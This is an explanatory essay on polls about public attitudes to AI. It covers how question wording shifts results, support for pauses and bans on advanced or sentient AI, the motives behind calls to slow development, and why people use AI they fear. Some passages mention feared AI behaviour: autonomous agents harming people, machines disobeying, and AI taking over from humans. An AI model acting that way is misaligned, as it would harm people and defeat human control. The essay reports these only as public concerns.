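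In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing unease in September. In an earlier survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, carried out in April by King's College London (2026), 41% agreed that they were afraid of AI, but only 14% agreed strongly, and 28% disagreed. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, but another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed. These figures suggest that negative views are common in Britain but only a minority hold extreme ones. An American poll that combines "somewhat concerned" with "very concerned" can show a large majority even if people's feelings are similarly mild.

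### How the question affects the answer

In March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about a technology causing the end of the human race, far fewer than the 73% who worried about AI in the Quinnipiac poll six months later. The YouGov figure should be the higher one, since anyone who fears that AI will end the human race must also fear that a technology will.

Part of the difference may be a real change in opinion between March and September, but the wording probably matters too. Naming AI brings a particular danger to mind, whereas "a technology" leaves people to think of their own. Quinnipiac also asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival. A person can be concerned about a potential threat while expecting humanity to overcome it, but someone concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race is worried about extinction itself.

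Even small changes to a survey can move a result by several points. In a YouGov poll on May 9–11, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks later, only Democrats reached that figure, and the share among Independents was 59%. Earlier questions in a survey can also affect answers by changing what people are thinking about. That may be why two groups of Americans in the experiments by Coleman and colleagues gave such different priority to preventing extinction.

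Letting people say they don't know seems to affect the minority answers most. Pew gave respondents that option in February, and 16% took it, while 19% said the pace of AI was about right and 2% said it was too slow. AP-NORC's published answers leave almost no room for undecided people, and the figures for "about right" and "too slow" were higher, at 27% and 8%. If opinion did not change between the two polls, nearly everyone who was unsure chose one of these answers, which are more favourable to AI, when they had to decide. The majority who think AI is moving too fast would then be fairly firm in their view.

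Questions that offer only a careful path and a reckless one produce the largest majorities:

- In May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted them to move quickly even at the price of mistakes, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).
- In December 2025, about eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks and two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported.
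- In September 2026, 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

Few people would choose mistakes over getting it right, so the first question is a poor measure of how much delay they would accept. The Fox News result is more informative because the faster option mentioned China, a reason for speed that many Americans take seriously, and still only a fifth of voters chose it. But "careful" does not have to mean slow, and a person could choose it hoping for both safety and speed.

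### Pauses and bans

Support for halting AI varies far more than support for slowing it. Support for a halt is highest when questions ask about a single proposal. In 2023, the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, which used nationally representative samples of Americans, found that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that had called for a pause in 2023, polled 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe.

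| Proposal | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban smarter-than-human AI (2023) | Not supporting the ban | 63% |
| Pause advanced AI until it is proven safe (2025) | Not supporting the pause | Just under two-thirds |
| Pause because AI is already good enough (September 2026) | Continue because of the benefits | 48% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (September 2026) | Slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |

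The halving of support for a halt in this table, even as warnings intensified, is more likely to reflect the wording of the questions than a change in opinion. Support probably falls when people see an attractive alternative. In the last row, 47% chose to slow down, and many of them might have accepted a pause if the question had offered no milder measure. Some people also agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which would raise the first two figures. The proposals differ too, since a ban could be permanent, while a pause ends once developers meet a condition.

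Slightly more people would ban sentient AI than smarter-than-human AI, which is surprising because the ability to feel does not obviously make a machine more dangerous than superior intelligence does. Fear is a better explanation than compassion, though some people might support the ban to prevent machines from suffering. Most of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought sentient AI would be more dangerous than other AI. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, asked about 16 concerns relating to AI, people worried least about AI suffering. People may associate feelings with a will of one's own, and a machine with its own will could refuse to obey. The ban might also appeal to people who think feeling is what makes humans distinctive.

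Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2024, 41% of the public told Dreksler and colleagues that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. A year earlier, 69% had supported a ban on sentient AI. Some people may support a ban for now without wanting to rule out such AI forever.

### What people want to prevent

A person could want slower AI development to prevent extinction, keep humans in charge, protect jobs, or stop criminals and governments from misusing AI, or because they distrust AI companies. Most Americans share several of these concerns, so how common each concern is does not show which one most affects support for slowing AI.

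*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting American workers, and about as many want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. If each figure is close to 80%, at least 60% of adults must want both. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver who named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern, and then brought up *The Terminator*. A poll limited to either extinction or employment would have missed part of his opinion.

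In the Pew surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65% of 2,064 adults expected fewer jobs and 18% expected more. But between the two Pew surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only one point. This suggests that fear for jobs is not the main source of general concern, unless the people who became pessimistic about jobs were already concerned about AI for other reasons.

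Fear for jobs also does not lead people to support every measure that would protect jobs. The Argument reports that voters oppose banning automation in most industries. The exceptions are software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. People may become more willing to restrict AI once they see it take jobs, in which case today's polls underestimate future support for restrictions.

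More people worry about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents (52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac poll). In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least a quarter of all respondents had that concern and worried more about misuse than about autonomous AI. They may have imagined terrorists using AI to design a virus. Such a virus could cause extinction without leaving any successors, whereas a takeover by autonomous AI would replace humans with machines. Polls on whether AI threatens humanity don't separate these outcomes, so they are poor evidence of how people feel about being replaced by AI.

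They also don't show whether people would object to AI taking over peacefully. The opposition to AI rule in the Blue Rose poll and the demand for human control suggest that many would. But people may want control mainly to avoid being killed or impoverished, and they might care less about it if they felt safe.

Distrust of AI companies is widespread and growing. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. An earlier survey, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), found that 47% thought people or organisations that did not represent their interests were leading AI development, up from 37% a year before. About half of Politico's respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and only 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing. These views are compatible, because people may think an executive is honest about the danger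 of the company's product and still not trust that executive to manage it.

Distrust could lead people to favour outside regulation over a slowdown. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in early 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But about four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people preferred that scientific organisations and government regulators decide how advanced AI develops, and ranked AI companies fourth.

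Most Democrats and most Republicans support protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so those concerns do not readily explain why Democrats are more likely to say AI development is moving too fast. The parties differ more on the environment, which Democrats emphasise, and on economic growth and competition with China, which matter more to Republicans. Some of the disagreement about pace may therefore reflect how much harm people think a slowdown would do, rather than how dangerous they think AI is.

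Clearer Thinking looked at which kinds of people worry about AI using regression analysis, which estimates how strongly one factor goes with an opinion while holding others constant. The model explained only 8% of the differences in concern. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only noticeable predictors of more worry, and both were weak. Politics had no significant effect, which fits YouGov's 2023 figures better than its 2026 ones. The analysis doesn't show which worry makes people want AI slowed.

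Złotowski and colleagues found experimentally that people opposed robotics research more after learning that robots could disobey. This is evidence that the prospect of losing control can cause opposition. But the study combined jobs and safety in one measure, and its participants in 2017 were judging robots, not chatbots or superintelligence.

A similar experiment could separate the motives for slowing AI. Researchers could ask all participants whether they support the same slowdown, after telling one group that displaced workers would keep their full income, another that tests had ruled out AI escaping human control, and a third that criminals could not use the systems. If participants believed these reassurances, the one that reduced support most would suggest which concern matters most. Few Americans trust AI companies, so the reassurances would have to come from someone else.

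### Why people use what they fear

Americans are using AI more, but their views of it have not improved. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never did so fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found growing chatbot use and mostly negative views of AI, even among younger adults.

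Many people who use AI also worry about it. In August 2026, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that half of Americans were worried about AI and that worry was nearly as common among daily users (48%). The share who were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Utah schoolteacher who uses AI to write assignments and help with tests, and who wants much stricter rules to protect children and privacy.

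A person who uses AI can consistently support a law to slow its development. If she alone stopped using it, she would lose the benefit and have almost no effect on whether anyone builds a dangerous system, whereas a law that slowed every company could reduce the risk. People who drive to work and vote for a tax on petrol are in a similar position. The argument is weaker for users as a group, since their subscriptions help to pay for the next generation of AI.

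Some people also have little choice about using AI. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% over the same months of 2025, and an employee whose manager expects them to use AI cannot easily refuse. In Britain, 48% told King's College London that they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, while 43% said they would use AI in the future. At least some of that 43% are probably reluctant.

Worry may still reduce use somewhat. YouGov (2026) found in March that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% versus 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% versus 28%). Liberals are also more worried about AI ending humanity. However, they may avoid AI for other reasons, such as its effect on the environment or on artists, and rarely using AI may itself make people more worried about it.

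Many people probably distinguish the chatbot they use from the systems they fear. Politico's question made this distinction easy by describing present AI as "good enough". Someone who chose a pause could keep the AI they had and give up only future systems. A ban on existing chatbots would presumably be less popular, because it would take away something people use.

More people want AI slowed than stopped, partly because they hope for future benefits from it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but are also optimistic about scientific advances. Someone with a sick parent might fear AI and still want the drugs it could discover. Slowing AI seems to allow more time to make it safe while still providing the drugs, whereas stopping it means giving them up or waiting indefinitely.

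People may also think that nobody can stop AI. The Future of Life Institute found that Americans wanted strong safeguards even though they saw AI development as inevitable, and the Minnesota truck driver said there was nothing he could do to control it. People who feel this way may choose the strongest measure that seems achievable. Others are uncertain. Someone who sees a small chance of catastrophe and a large chance of better medicine can reasonably want more testing before deciding whether to go further.

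In a Politico poll, 17% of Americans said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, while in a Quinnipiac poll, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. The polls used different samples, but the gap suggests that many people would stop AI development because of a danger they consider possible rather than almost certain. Even so, few voters name AI among their top political issues.
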